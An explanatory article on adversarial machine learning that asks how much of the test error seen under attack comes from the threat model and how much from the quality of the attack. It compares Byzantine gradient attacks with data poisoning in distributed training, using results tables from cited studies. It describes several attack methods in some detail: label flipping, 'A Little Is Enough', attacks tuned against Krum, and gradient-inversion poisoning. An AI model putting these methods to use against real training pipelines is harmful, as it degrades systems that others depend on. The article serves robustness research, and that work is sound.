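# Test Error Under Attack: How Much Comes from the Threat Model and How Much from the Quality of the Attack

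## What does it mean for the cost of an attack to come from the threat model?

In machine learning, a training procedure, or learner, adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the training examples. The trained model is judged by its test error, which is its error on examples not used in training. This estimates its error on the whole distribution the examples come from.

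An attacker can raise the test error by corrupting the training data, interfering with the training process or altering the inputs to the finished model. Researchers compare attackers by running attacks and measuring the damage, but the results are hard to interpret. Suppose that, in experiments, attackers who control a computer's messages during training do more harm than attackers who can only change the data stored on it. Control over messages may be the more harmful power. But the experimenters may also have had good attacks on messages and mediocre ones on data, in which case the gap is mostly due to the state of attack research. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*. Experiments had consistently found this gap between the two kinds of attacker, and nobody knew whether it was inherent or came from the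 "suboptimality of practical attacks".

### Training with many workers

Their setting is distributed training, in which many machines train one model. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, describe the standard arrangement: a central server and n workers, each with its own portion of the data. Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current parameters θₜ to every worker. Each worker computes a gradient on its own data, which is a vector pointing in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and sends it back. The server combines the n vectors into one and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way:

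θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

Here γ is the step size and F is the combining rule. In ordinary distributed gradient descent, F is the plain average. In a stochastic version, which takes less computation, each worker estimates its gradient from randomly drawn examples.

Sometimes the workers belong to strangers. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a language model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) over ordinary internet links, with participants who could join and leave freely. *Agora* (2026) reports a smaller open run, of 8.6 billion parameters, that used hardware from 330 contributor nodes over 40 days. In runs like these, some workers may be faulty or hostile. The theory assumes that f of the n workers misbehave and that the server does not know which ones. It also assumes f < n/2, because once half the workers misbehave, no algorithm can, in general,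 guarantee a low loss on the honest workers' data.

Plain averaging breaks down long before that. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) showed that no rule that takes a linear combination of the workers' vectors tolerates even one worker that can send anything. Suppose nine honest workers each send the number 1, and an attacker who controls the tenth wants the average to be −10. The attacker sends −109, since (9 − 109)/10 = −10, and could hit any other target in the same way.

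A robust aggregation rule replaces the average so that a minority cannot control the result. The median is a simple example. For the ten numbers above, it is 1 whatever the tenth worker sends. For vectors, a server can take the median of each coordinate, or use a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Boudou and colleagues use a general criterion, which requires that for any group of n − f of the vectors, the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average is at most κ times the group's variance in the direction where it varies most. A smaller κ means a more robust rule.

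This guarantee weakens as the honest gradients spread out, which happens when the workers hold different kinds of data. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) notes that when data differ severely between workers, honest updates from a minority can look anomalous. A rule that discards outliers may then discard honest workers, and an attacker is harder to detect.

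### Three threat models

A threat model specifies what an attacker may do, what they may know and when they may act. An attack is one strategy that the threat model permits. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks similarly, by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

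In **data poisoning**, the attacker corrupts training data but otherwise follows the training procedure. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of email users who mark spam as legitimate to spoil a spam filter. Their machines compute correct gradients from false labels. A poisoned worker therefore always sends a gradient of the real loss function on some set of data. In Boudou and colleagues' version, the attacker knows the distributions behind the honest workers' data and can design a worker's entire data set, but must fix it before training begins.

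A **Byzantine failure** is arbitrary behaviour by a worker. The term comes from distributed computing and covers hardware faults as well as sabotage. A Byzantine worker can send any vector in place of a gradient, so its updates "need not correspond to any real local dataset", as the survey puts it. It can send a different vector each round, collude with other Byzantine workers, and see everything that the honest workers and the server exchange.

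**Evasion** comes after training. The attacker leaves the model alone and changes an input at test time, within a permitted set, to make the model err. For images the set might contain every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some amount ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the contest as a maximisation inside a minimisation. For an input x with label y, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that gives the highest loss, and the learner looks for parameters θ that keep this highest loss low on average:

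minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over permitted δ of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ]

### Worst-case cost and attack shortfall

Fix a learner and a data distribution, and write E(a) for the expected test error under attack a. The worst-case cost of a threat model A is

W(A) = sup E(a), over all attacks a that A permits.

The supremum is the smallest number that no permitted attack exceeds. A maximum might not exist, since an attacker who can send vectors of any size may always have a larger one that does slightly more damage. The attack shortfall of a, W(A) − E(a), is how far a falls short of the worst case, and it is never negative.

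Now let a be the attack that someone ran under threat model A, and b the attack that someone ran under B. Writing each error as worst-case cost minus shortfall and subtracting gives

E(a) − E(b) = [W(A) − W(B)] + [shortfall of b − shortfall of a].

The first bracket on the right is the part that comes from the threat models, and the second is the part that comes from the quality of the attacks. An experiment measures only the left-hand side, so it cannot determine the size of each part.

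Suppose the attack under A reaches 40% error and the attack under B reaches 25%. If the true worst case is 40% under both, the threat models are equally harmful, and the 15-point gap is entirely the shortfall of the attack under B. Suppose instead that someone proves no attack under B can exceed 30%. Then the true worst cases differ by at least 10 points, and a better attack under A would only widen that difference. The attack under B fell short by at most 5 points.

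Shortfalls can also hide a difference between threat models. If both attacks reach 25% test error, the threat models may still differ widely, because an undiscovered attack under A could reach 40%.

A new attack can raise the known minimum of a worst-case cost, but failed attacks cannot establish its maximum, however many are tried. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) met this limit in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, which compares data sets instead of threat models. They ran four leading poisoning attacks on linear classifiers, adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean training set. Error rose by less than 4 percentage points on the task of telling handwritten sixes from nines, and by more than 30 on the Enron email data. Attacks built on similar ideas can miss the same opportunities, so the fact that all four did about equally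 well on most data sets does not show that they had reached the maximum. Suya and colleagues could not determine from these experiments whether the digits were "inherently robust" or only resilient to current attacks. They defined an optimal attack as one that attains the highest possible error within the budget (a shortfall of zero, in the terms used here) and worked out its behaviour for idealised bell-curve data, since estimating it for real benchmarks was too hard.

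### What a separation proof needs

Proving that threat model A is strictly more harmful than threat model B requires one damaging attack under A and a guarantee that covers every possible attack under B, including unknown ones. The attack gives a lower bound on the harm possible under A, and the guarantee gives an upper bound, or certificate, for B. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, the difference comes from the threat models rather than the quality of the attacks.

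A Byzantine worker can invent a poisoned data set, compute gradients on it and send them, so every data poisoning attack is also a Byzantine attack. Farhadkhani and colleagues say that the Byzantine threat model subsumes the poisoning one. With the same number of bad workers, the Byzantine worst case is therefore at least as bad as the poisoning worst case. This leaves open whether the Byzantine worst case is strictly worse.

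Giving an adversary more powers does not always let it do more harm. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) compares an adversary who sees the learner's data sample before choosing how to corrupt it with one who has to choose without seeing it. The paper proves that seeing the sample makes the adversary no more powerful.

The central theorem of Boudou and colleagues separates the two threat models by giving one Byzantine attack that causes a larger generalisation error (defined below) than any data poisoning attack can, by a factor that depends on n and f. The theorem shows only that there *exist* a loss function and data distributions for which this holds, so it does not guarantee the same gap on a given real data set. It also requires at least a third of the workers to misbehave, and it covers only one robust aggregation rule, SMEA, which averages the n −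 f gradients whose spread is smallest.

### Two meanings of "stronger" and of "optimisation"

People call an evasion attack stronger for two unrelated reasons. One is that the threat model permits more. Doubling ε, the amount by which each pixel may change, enlarges the set of permitted attacks and can raise the worst-case cost. The other is that the attacker searches the same set more thoroughly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* describes the fast gradient sign method, a popular early attack, as a one-step attempt at the inner maximisation. An attack that takes many small steps and corrects its course may find a worse input within the same limits. If it does, the worst-case cost stays the same, but the attack's shortfall from it shrinks.

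The attacker's knowledge is part of the threat model. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture. They write that the main reason to study such attacks is to test systems against worst-case adversaries. Full knowledge allows better attacks, but an attacker can still use it badly, so a white-box experiment can also have a large shortfall.

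"Optimisation" is also ambiguous, because the attacker optimises when searching for a damaging attack and the learner optimises when fitting the model. A "suboptimal attack" is a failure of the attacker's search, whereas "optimisation error" is an established technical term that concerns only the learner.

### The learner's share of the cost

The definition of worst-case cost holds the learner fixed because a different learner has a different worst case. Under Byzantine failures, the plain average has no defence against a single bad worker, while a good robust rule can limit the damage. But Peng and colleagues proved that under label poisoning, where the attacker can change only the labels of a worker's examples, the plain average beats leading robust rules if the workers' data differ enough from one another. Their experiments supported this result.

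The argument for plain averaging under label poisoning depends on how far a false label can push a gradient. Suppose that no poisoned gradient lies further than a distance D from the honest average, and that a share p of the workers is poisoned. The plain average then moves by at most p × D. A robust rule adds error of its own when the workers' data differ, because it may mistake unusual honest workers for poisoned ones. A Byzantine worker can send any gradient, so D has no limit and the argument for averaging no longer holds.

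To claim that one threat model adds more test error than another, we have to specify a learner or a set of learners. Suppose learner P has a worst-case test error of 40% under threat model A and 30% under B, while learner Q has 30% under both. Moving from B to A adds 10 points for anyone committed to P, but it may add nothing for anyone free to choose a learner, since Q does as well under A as either learner does under B. However, if the lowest worst-case error that any learner can achieve is higher under A than under B, then the learner that does best under B must have a higher worst-case error under A.

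The SMEA theorem applies to one kind of learner, while Farhadkhani and colleagues prove a minimum error under data poisoning for the broad class of algorithms that learn from the workers' gradients. Results of these two types can suggest opposite conclusions without contradicting each other.

A parallel case from learning theory shows that the answer can depend entirely on the choice of learners. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang et al., 2025) compares two ways of corrupting a training set. Under malicious noise, the attacker can replace only examples selected at random, each with probability η. Under nasty noise, the attacker sees the whole data set first and then chooses about the same number of examples to corrupt. Nasty noise is at least as hard to handle by definition, so the question is whether it is strictly harder.

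With unlimited computing time, it hardly matters whether the noise is malicious or nasty, because a brute-force search gets the error down to the order of the noise rate η in both cases. For efficient algorithms that must work on any data distribution, Blanc and colleagues prove a near-equivalence. If one such algorithm can learn a class of functions to error ε under malicious noise at rate η, another can learn it under nasty noise at the same rate with error only slightly above ε + η. But if the data distribution is fixed in advance, nasty noise can be much harder to handle. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any factor r, however large, there are problems that an efficient algorithm can learn with malicious noise at some rate η, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. For algorithms that ignore contradictory examples (the same input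 with opposite labels), the gap shrinks to a factor of two in the noise rate.

### Two routes to a high test loss

An attack on training can harm the final model in two ways, and the theory treats them separately. Write R(θ) for the expected loss on new data and R̂(θ) for the average loss on the honest workers' training data. Both leave out the misbehaving workers, whose data nobody wants the model to fit. The excess risk of a trained model θ̂ is the amount by which R(θ̂) exceeds the lowest value of R that any parameters achieve. It splits into three parts:

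R(θ̂) − min R = [R(θ̂) − R̂(θ̂)] + [R̂(θ̂) − min R̂] + [min R̂ − min R]

The first bracket is the generalisation error, the difference between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data. The second is the optimisation error, which measures how far training stopped above the best achievable fit to the honest data. The third is at most zero on average. The parameters that are best for the whole distribution are also available as a fit to the training set, so the best fit to the training set does at least as well there. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, prove that step and use the split to study ordinary training without attackers. Dropping the third bracket leaves an inequality:

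expected excess risk ≤ generalisation error + optimisation error

Suppose an attacked model has a loss of 0.30 on honest training data, where 0.10 was achievable, and a loss of 0.45 on new data. Its optimisation error is then 0.20 and its generalisation error is 0.15.

An attack can raise test error without hurting generalisation in the technical sense, though writers often say "hurts generalisation" when they mean only that test error went up. An attack that ruins the model entirely may cause almost no generalisation error, because the model is then as bad on its training data as on any other data, and all the damage is optimisation error.

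Boudou and colleagues point out that most earlier theory on robust distributed training dealt with optimisation error, while their own theorem deals with generalisation error. Two threat models can have the same worst case for one of these errors and different worst cases for the other. Adding the two worst cases does not necessarily give the worst-case test error either, because the attack that most harms the fit to the training data may not be the one that most increases the gap between error on training data and error on new data. A proved difference in generalisation error therefore does not by itself establish an equal difference in test error.

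## What did experiments find when they compared Byzantine attacks with data poisoning?

In most published comparisons, the strongest Byzantine attack raised test error more than the strongest data poisoning attack, in one case by 75 percentage points. Boudou and colleagues list several of these comparisons as motivation for their theorem. The researchers who ran them were testing a new attack or defence, and poisoning was one of several attacks they tried. They were not trying to compare threat models.

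### What the attacks do

The usual poisoning attack in these experiments is label flipping. On a task with ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, the attacker relabels every example of class y as class 9 − y, so a picture of a 0 is labelled 9. The attacker does this once, before training, and doesn't need to know anything about the defence or anyone else's data.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) introduced Mimic, an attack in which all the misbehaving workers copy one honest worker's messages. No rule can filter out the copies, because they are identical to an honest message, but they make that worker's data count several times. Boudou and colleagues class Mimic as simulated data poisoning, which is roughly right, since a worker holding a copy of the target's data would send much the same gradients. But Karimireddy and colleagues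 choose whom to copy by watching the honest workers' messages during training, which an attacker who must fix the data in advance cannot do.

The other common attacks change the gradients directly. In sign flipping, a worker sends its true gradient multiplied by −1, which pushes the model towards a higher loss. In inner product manipulation, also called Fall of Empires, the attackers send a negative multiple of the honest workers' average gradient. If the multiple is small, the vector is hard to tell from ordinary variation, but it still moves the model the wrong way if the server uses it.

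"A Little Is Enough" exploits the natural spread of honest gradients. In each coordinate, the attackers send the honest mean minus z standard deviations, with z small enough that the value looks ordinary. Karimireddy and colleagues used 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and set z to about 0.25. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about 8 of the 20 honest workers fall below the attackers' value. Together with the 5 attackers they make 13 of 25, a majority, so the median lands on the attackers' value. The bias is small in each round but accumulates over training.

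Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed attacks for particular aggregation rules. In every round, the attacker works out which way each model parameter would move without an attack, then looks for messages that push the combined model as far as possible in the opposite direction. Krum, for example, selects the vector closest to its neighbours. To beat it, the attacker makes one harmful vector and surrounds it with near-copies from the other compromised workers. If Krum does not select the harmful vector, the attacker halves the size of the push and tries again.

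### Where Byzantine attacks did more harm

Fang and colleagues simulated 100 workers, 20 of them compromised. They ran their attacks with full knowledge, where the attacker sees every worker's data and messages, and with partial knowledge, where the attacker sees only those of the compromised workers. The table gives some of their test errors, in per cent, for neural networks on three tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), images of tissue from cancer patients, and breast cancer diagnosis from 30 measurements. "Random" is a Byzantine attack that sends random values drawn to resemble the workers' ordinary messages.

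| Task and rule | No attack | Random | Label flipping | Optimised, partial knowledge | Optimised, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Krum | 11 | 10 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| Digits, trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Digits, median | 6 | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| Tissue, Krum | 29 | 30 | 43 | 73 | 81 |
| Tissue, trimmed mean | 17 | 25 | 37 | 69 | 69 |
| Breast cancer, Krum | 3 | 4 | 14 | 17 | 17 |

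Fang and colleagues tested fifteen combinations of task, model and rule, and both versions of the optimised attack did more harm than label flipping in every one. The 75-point gap came from pictures of clothing, where error under Krum was 16% with label flipping and 91% with the full-knowledge attack.

They also tried a more sophisticated poisoning attack, which alternates between training a model on the poisoned data and adjusting the poisoned examples to make that model worse. The attack was so slow that they trained only a simple linear classifier on 6,000 digits. Generating 240 poisoned examples took ten days on a graphics processor. When one machine trained on all the data, these examples raised test error from 10% to 16%. When the examples were spread over the 20 compromised workers, error rose by only 1 or 2 points under Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. The partial-knowledge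 Byzantine attack raised error from 23% to 85% under Krum, but only from 13% to 19% under the median.

This was not a fair test of poisoning. Fang and colleagues had designed the poisoned data for a learner with no robust rule. They also used little of it. The 20 compromised workers, out of 100, would have held about 1,200 clean examples between them, so most of their data was still clean, although the data poisoning threat model lets the attacker replace all of it.

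*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared five attacks on the digits task, with 4 Byzantine workers out of 17 and a very uneven mix of digits on each worker. Its defence, nearest neighbour mixing, replaces each worker's vector with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including the vector itself, before the aggregation rule runs. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean more harm. Ordinary averaging reached 98% without any attack.

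| Rule | A Little Is Enough | Fall of Empires | Sign flipping | Label flipping | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 10 | 51 | 13 | 87 |
| Median | 69 | 19 | 28 | 33 | 64 |
| Trimmed mean | 76 | 70 | 27 | 37 | 90 |
| Geometric median | 92 | 66 | 58 | 94 | 97 |
| Mixing + Krum | 78 | 70 | 82 | 93 | 98 |
| Mixing + median | 81 | 75 | 85 | 93 | 97 |
| Mixing + trimmed mean | 79 | 80 | 85 | 95 | 96 |
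| Mixing + geometric median | 81 | 75 | 86 | 94 | 97 |

With mixing, accuracy stayed at 93% or more under label flipping and Mimic, but fell to between 70% and 86% under the three attacks on gradients.

Boudou and colleagues also cite accuracy curves from the 25-worker experiments of Karimireddy and colleagues. They cite two more papers by Allouah and co-authors, one on the trade-off between privacy and robustness (2023) and one on learning with untrusted participants (2025). All of these works use attacks from the same small set.

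### Where poisoning did as much harm

Without mixing, the results of Allouah and colleagues are much less one-sided. Label flipping reduced Krum's accuracy to 13%, barely better than guessing among ten digits and statistically indistinguishable from the 10% under the two best gradient attacks. Against the trimmed mean, label flipping did far more harm than either A Little Is Enough or Fall of Empires. The worst attack against each rule was still a gradient attack, but sometimes the margin was smaller than the noise. For the trimmed mean, accuracy was 27% under sign flipping and 37% under label flipping, with a standard deviation of 21 points across the five label-flipping runs. Allouah and colleagues tried three attacks on gradients and only two on data, which gave Byzantine attacks more chances to produce the worst result.

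On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the experiments used the same five attacks with 2 Byzantine workers out of 17. A Little Is Enough was much more damaging than label flipping and brought some defences down to about 10% accuracy, but the other three attacks, including sign flipping and Fall of Empires, behaved much like label flipping. Someone who had not thought of that one good attack on gradients would therefore have found little difference between the threat models on this data set.

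In the breast cancer experiment of Fang and colleagues, error under Krum was 14% with label flipping and 17% with the optimised attacks. The test set had 114 examples, so the difference is three or four patients.

Mimic can also do serious damage when each worker holds only a few kinds of digit. In the experiments of Karimireddy and colleagues, it cut accuracy to 37% under Krum and 64% under the median, while plain averaging still reached 93%. When every worker had a similar mix of digits, all the robust rules stayed above 90%. Mimic aggravates a weakness these rules already have. The median ignored workers with unusual data even when there were no attackers. On data where some digits were rare and each worker held only a few kinds, it therefore reached 80% accuracy, while plain averaging reached 99%.

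### Which error did the attacks raise?

Test accuracy does not separate optimisation error from generalisation error, and neither table reports the loss on honest training data. A model with 10% accuracy on ten digits almost certainly does as badly on the training images, so nearly all of its error is probably optimisation error. In the intermediate cases, it is hard to say how much is. Fang and colleagues report that training error kept falling until convergence during their attacks, so the server would have detected nothing unusual, but they do not say how low it went.

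Boudou and colleagues' theorem concerns generalisation error, but the largest gaps in the tables probably reflect a failure to fit the training data, which limits how far the theorem can explain the experiments. The share of misbehaving workers was also below a quarter in both tables, less than the third the theorem requires.

The size of the gap also depends on which model the experimenters evaluate. Allouah and colleagues report the best accuracy at any point in training, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues average over the last 150 steps. Fang and colleagues evaluated both the final model and the best model from any round for the digits network under the median. The final model's test error was 16% under label flipping and 28% under the partial-knowledge attack. The best model's error was 6% under label flipping, the same as without an attack, and 11% under the partial-knowledge attack.

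### How much could better attacks change the picture?

A Byzantine worker can do anything that a poisoned worker can, so the worst Byzantine attack must do at least as much harm as the worst data poisoning attack. But the random Byzantine attack of Fang and colleagues did less harm than label flipping in nine of the fifteen combinations, the same in five and more in only one. Someone with no better Byzantine attack would have wrongly concluded that data poisoning is the more harmful threat model. On digits with Krum, the random attack gave 10% error and the best optimised attack gave 77%, so the random attack fell at least 67 points short of the worst case. The experiments do not rule out that label flipping falls equally far short of the worst data poisoning attack.

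Much of the optimised attacks' success depends on knowing the aggregation rule. On the digits task with a linear classifier, the partial-knowledge attack on Krum produced 70% error when the server used Krum. An attack built for the trimmed mean produced 14% error against Krum, the same as no attack. An attack built for Krum produced 15% error when the server used the trimmed mean, compared with 13% for label flipping. A poisoning attacker could also choose data to target a particular rule, but label flipping does not use this knowledge.

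A similar problem affects the clearest result in the *Fixing by Mixing* table. Allouah and colleagues used optimised versions of A Little Is Enough and Fall of Empires. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) describes one way to optimise A Little Is Enough, in which the attacker picks the z that moves the rule's output furthest in every round. An attack like this adapts when the server adds a new defence, while label flipping stays the same. That could be why the gap is so consistent once mixing is in place. The table is also consistent with an inherent gap that the weaker rules hid by failing under almost any attack.

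Tuning cannot explain the whole gap between Byzantine attacks and data poisoning. Karimireddy and colleagues fixed the strengths of both attacks in advance, without adjusting them to the aggregation rule, and Boudou and colleagues still count the resulting curves as evidence of the gap. But the Byzantine workers in those experiments computed new messages from the honest gradients in every round, while the flipped labels never changed.

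The Byzantine attacks may also have been weaker than the best possible ones. Fang and colleagues say that the approximations in their attack on Krum may make it suboptimal. For the trimmed mean, they show that their full-knowledge attack pushes the model as far as possible in the wrong direction within a single round, but a different attack could do more damage over many rounds. The true gap could therefore also be larger than the measured one.

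The amount of computation an attack needs matters in practice, though worst-case harm doesn't take it into account. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Shejwalkar and co-authors on federated learning in production described data poisoning as having limited harm, and gradient-based poisoning as requiring too much computation. Fang and colleagues spent ten days on 240 examples, which also suggests that computation is an obstacle. This is a good reason to worry less about poisoning by attackers with small budgets, but it is little evidence of what the threat model permits.

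Bouaziz and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is uneven because attackers who target gradients revise their attack in every round, while poisoners prepare theirs once. When the researchers let both kinds of attacker revise in every round, poisoning could reduce an image classifier to random guessing, but it was still less effective overall than attacking the gradients directly.

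## Can better-optimised data poisoning match attacks on gradients?

Better-optimised data poisoning is known to match attacks on gradients only against some learners, and only when the poisoner can supply new data at every training step. A poisoner who must prepare all the data before training does much less harm, even with the best known attacks.

### Poison prepared in advance

Untargeted poisoning aims to lower a model's overall accuracy rather than make it fail on chosen inputs. It is hard to optimise because the learner trains after the attacker has acted, so the attacker must work out how changing a poisoned image would alter the fully trained model. When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the attacker can compute this from equations that hold at its lowest point. This method doesn't work for neural networks, whose loss is not convex. Many older attacks also built their poisoned points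 one at a time, which takes too long for a large data set.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treated poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the learner responds by training. Their method uses second derivatives to estimate how the learner will respond, and generates tens of thousands of poisoned points at once. It did more damage than earlier attacks, but the damage was still small. Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network on MNIST digits by 1.1 percentage points, and that of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 points.

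Overwriting a model's parameters directly does far more damage than poisoning its training data. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) compared the two on the digits network in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. Poisoning lowered accuracy by 1.1 points while changing the parameters by 74% in relative size, whereas direct overwriting lowered it by 24.8 points with a change of at most 50%. The researchers asked whether poisoning attacks were "not sufficiently optimized yet" or whether some "intrinsic barrier" kept data from producing the most damaging parameters.

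They found evidence of both. Training settles at parameters w where the gradient over all the training data is zero. To make it settle at a bad w, the poison has to cancel the gradient of the clean data there:

g_clean(w) + ε · g_poison(w) = 0

Here ε is the amount of poison relative to the clean data, and each g is an average gradient. The equation has a solution only if some data can produce the required poison gradient. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, Lu and colleagues proved that the inner product of w with the poison's gradient cannot fall below about −0.28. If the clean gradient's inner product with w is 0.14, the poison must amount to at least half the clean data (0.14/0.28) for training to settle at w, whatever the poisoned examples contain. Least-squares regression has no such lower bound if the data can take any values, so any amount of poison, however small,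 is enough.

This bound covers every possible poisoned data set, but it applies to one target w at a time. An attacker with too little poison to reach one terrible model may still reach another that is nearly as bad.

Lu and colleagues also built a better attack. It first picks damaging parameters, then searches for data that makes the gradient zero at those parameters. With 3% poison, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 5.5 for the earlier attack, and the digits network's by 9.6, compared with 1.1. The earlier attack was therefore at least 8 points short of the worst case on CIFAR-10, if the attacker may use any pixel values.

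Much of the gain depended on poison with pixel values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the accuracy loss on digits fell from 9.6 points to 5.9. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) found that the same attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than one point when the poison had to consist of valid images.

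The new attack in that paper did much better under the same restriction. It differentiates through the whole training run to calculate how each pixel of the poison affects the final model's loss, then adjusts the pixels to do more damage. Replacing 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%) cut test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. Earlier attackers had struggled to lower accuracy by more percentage points than the percentage of data they corrupted, whereas this attack lowered it by nearly six times that percentage.

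The researchers had to make the learner respond more smoothly to small changes in the data for the calculation to work well. When they put the same images into the training set of a standard learner, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. An attacker who cannot choose how the victim trains can therefore still cause a large loss of accuracy.

The attacker had the same access in the old and new attacks, so the difference of more than 13 points on the modified learner came entirely from the old attack's lower quality.

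Some older poisoning results look far more destructive because the attacker controls more of the data. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), the attacker can alter the entire training set, which leaves the learner no clean examples. Small changes to the training images left ResNet-18 with 6.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10, below the 10% expected from guessing.

### Giving both attackers the same access

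Earlier theory had established an equivalence between poisoned data and malicious gradients for convex problems, but not for neural networks. To compare the two without the usual difference in timing, Bouaziz and colleagues let both kinds of attacker add messages to every training batch, making up 1% to 48% of it. The gradient attacker sends vectors, while the poisoner sends labelled images. Both know the current parameters, the update rule and the aggregation rule, but they can't see the honest batch, so they estimate the honest gradients from a separate sample of similar data.

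This set-up goes beyond the ordinary data poisoning threat model, and Bouaziz and colleagues call it a worst case and currently impractical. Its advantage is that the two attackers differ only in what they can send.

The poisoner starts from a malicious gradient and looks for images that would produce something like it. The technique, gradient inversion, comes from privacy research, where an eavesdropper reconstructs private training images from the gradients a worker has shared. The eavesdropper knows that a solution exists, because real images produced the gradient. A malicious gradient may not correspond to any image, so the poisoner looks for the closest match:

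minimise over permitted sets S of labelled images: mismatch(gradient of S, malicious gradient)

Bouaziz and colleagues imitated three gradient attacks. Gradient ascent makes the batch's average gradient point opposite to the honest one, so each step raises the loss. The orthogonal attack makes it perpendicular to the honest one, so training stalls. For both attacks, the mismatch depends only on the direction of the combined gradient. For A Little Is Enough, which stays within the natural spread of honest gradients to avoid detection, the mismatch is the squared distance to a specific vector.

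They trained a convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs (passes through the data), using either stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam, a common optimiser that normalises gradients before each step. With SGD they tried plain averaging and Multi-Krum, and with Adam only averaging. They also attacked a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, trained with Adam. They ran each setting four times, with different starting parameters and a different split of the data each time.

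Multi-Krum scores each vector by the squared distances to its nearest neighbours and averages the several vectors with the lowest scores, whereas Krum picks only one vector. Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum, but *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) contains the first proof that it is robust. The proof uses the coefficient κ defined earlier, but with the honest vectors' total variance in place of their variance in one direction. With one bad vector in ten, the smallest κ that holds is between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum averaging nine vectors, and between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum.

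Honest gradients usually vary a lot when each is computed from a single image, which weakens the guarantee and leaves room for an attack like A Little Is Enough.

### What the poisoned images achieved

With SGD and plain averaging, all three gradient attacks held accuracy at about 10%, no better than guessing, even when they controlled only 1% of each batch. Data poisoning sometimes matched this, even though every poisoned example was a valid image. At 1%, images that imitated A Little Is Enough made three of the four runs diverge, meaning that the parameters kept growing instead of settling, while images that imitated the other two attacks at most slowed training slightly.

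Multi-Krum with a tolerance of 10% bad vectors stopped some attacks but not others. When the attacker sent 5% of the gradients, accuracy was 63% under gradient ascent but only 15% under A Little Is Enough. Poisoned images designed to imitate A Little Is Enough also reduced accuracy drastically at 5%. Multi-Krum included 91% of their gradients in its average, compared with almost none of those from images imitating gradient ascent. The gradients from the A Little Is Enough images thus reproduced the attack's ability to evade the filter as well as its direction. However, gradients that passed the filter did not always do much damage, and Multi-Krum made the model more robust overall.

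The difference between attacking gradients and attacking images was clearest with Adam. The table shows the convolutional network's best validation accuracy, in per cent, with plain averaging. Without an attack, the accuracy was 67.1%.

| Share of batch | Ascent, gradients | Ascent, images | Orthogonal, gradients | Orthogonal, images | A Little Is Enough, gradients | A Little Is Enough, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
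| 1% | 10.0 | 66.4 | 9.9 | 66.4 | 10.2 | 66.3 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 66.5 | 9.9 | 65.3 | 10.3 | 66.3 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 63.6 | 10.1 | 63.9 | 10.1 | 65.7 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 61.2 | 10.1 | 62.5 | 10.2 | 62.1 |

The poisoned images mainly slowed training. The network reached its best accuracy after 4 epochs without an attack, and after 17 to 34 epochs with 20% poison.

Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam's normalisation keeps training from diverging as abruptly as it can with SGD. This suggests that the poison's success against SGD depended partly on the size of its gradients. But normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because gradient attacks still reduced the same network to chance accuracy under Adam.

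Adam does not always protect a model from poisoned images either. Images imitating gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack made the vision transformer unusable when their share was high enough. Images imitating A Little Is Enough, which were the most effective against the convolutional network with SGD, only slowed the transformer's training. Because the results depend so much on the choice of attack, the 61–63% in the table's last row is weak evidence of the worst that poisoned images could do to the convolutional network.

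All of these models were also small. The convolutional network's 67% accuracy is far below the 92% of the learner in the metagradient experiments, and Bouaziz and colleagues could not test larger models because gradient inversion takes too much computation.

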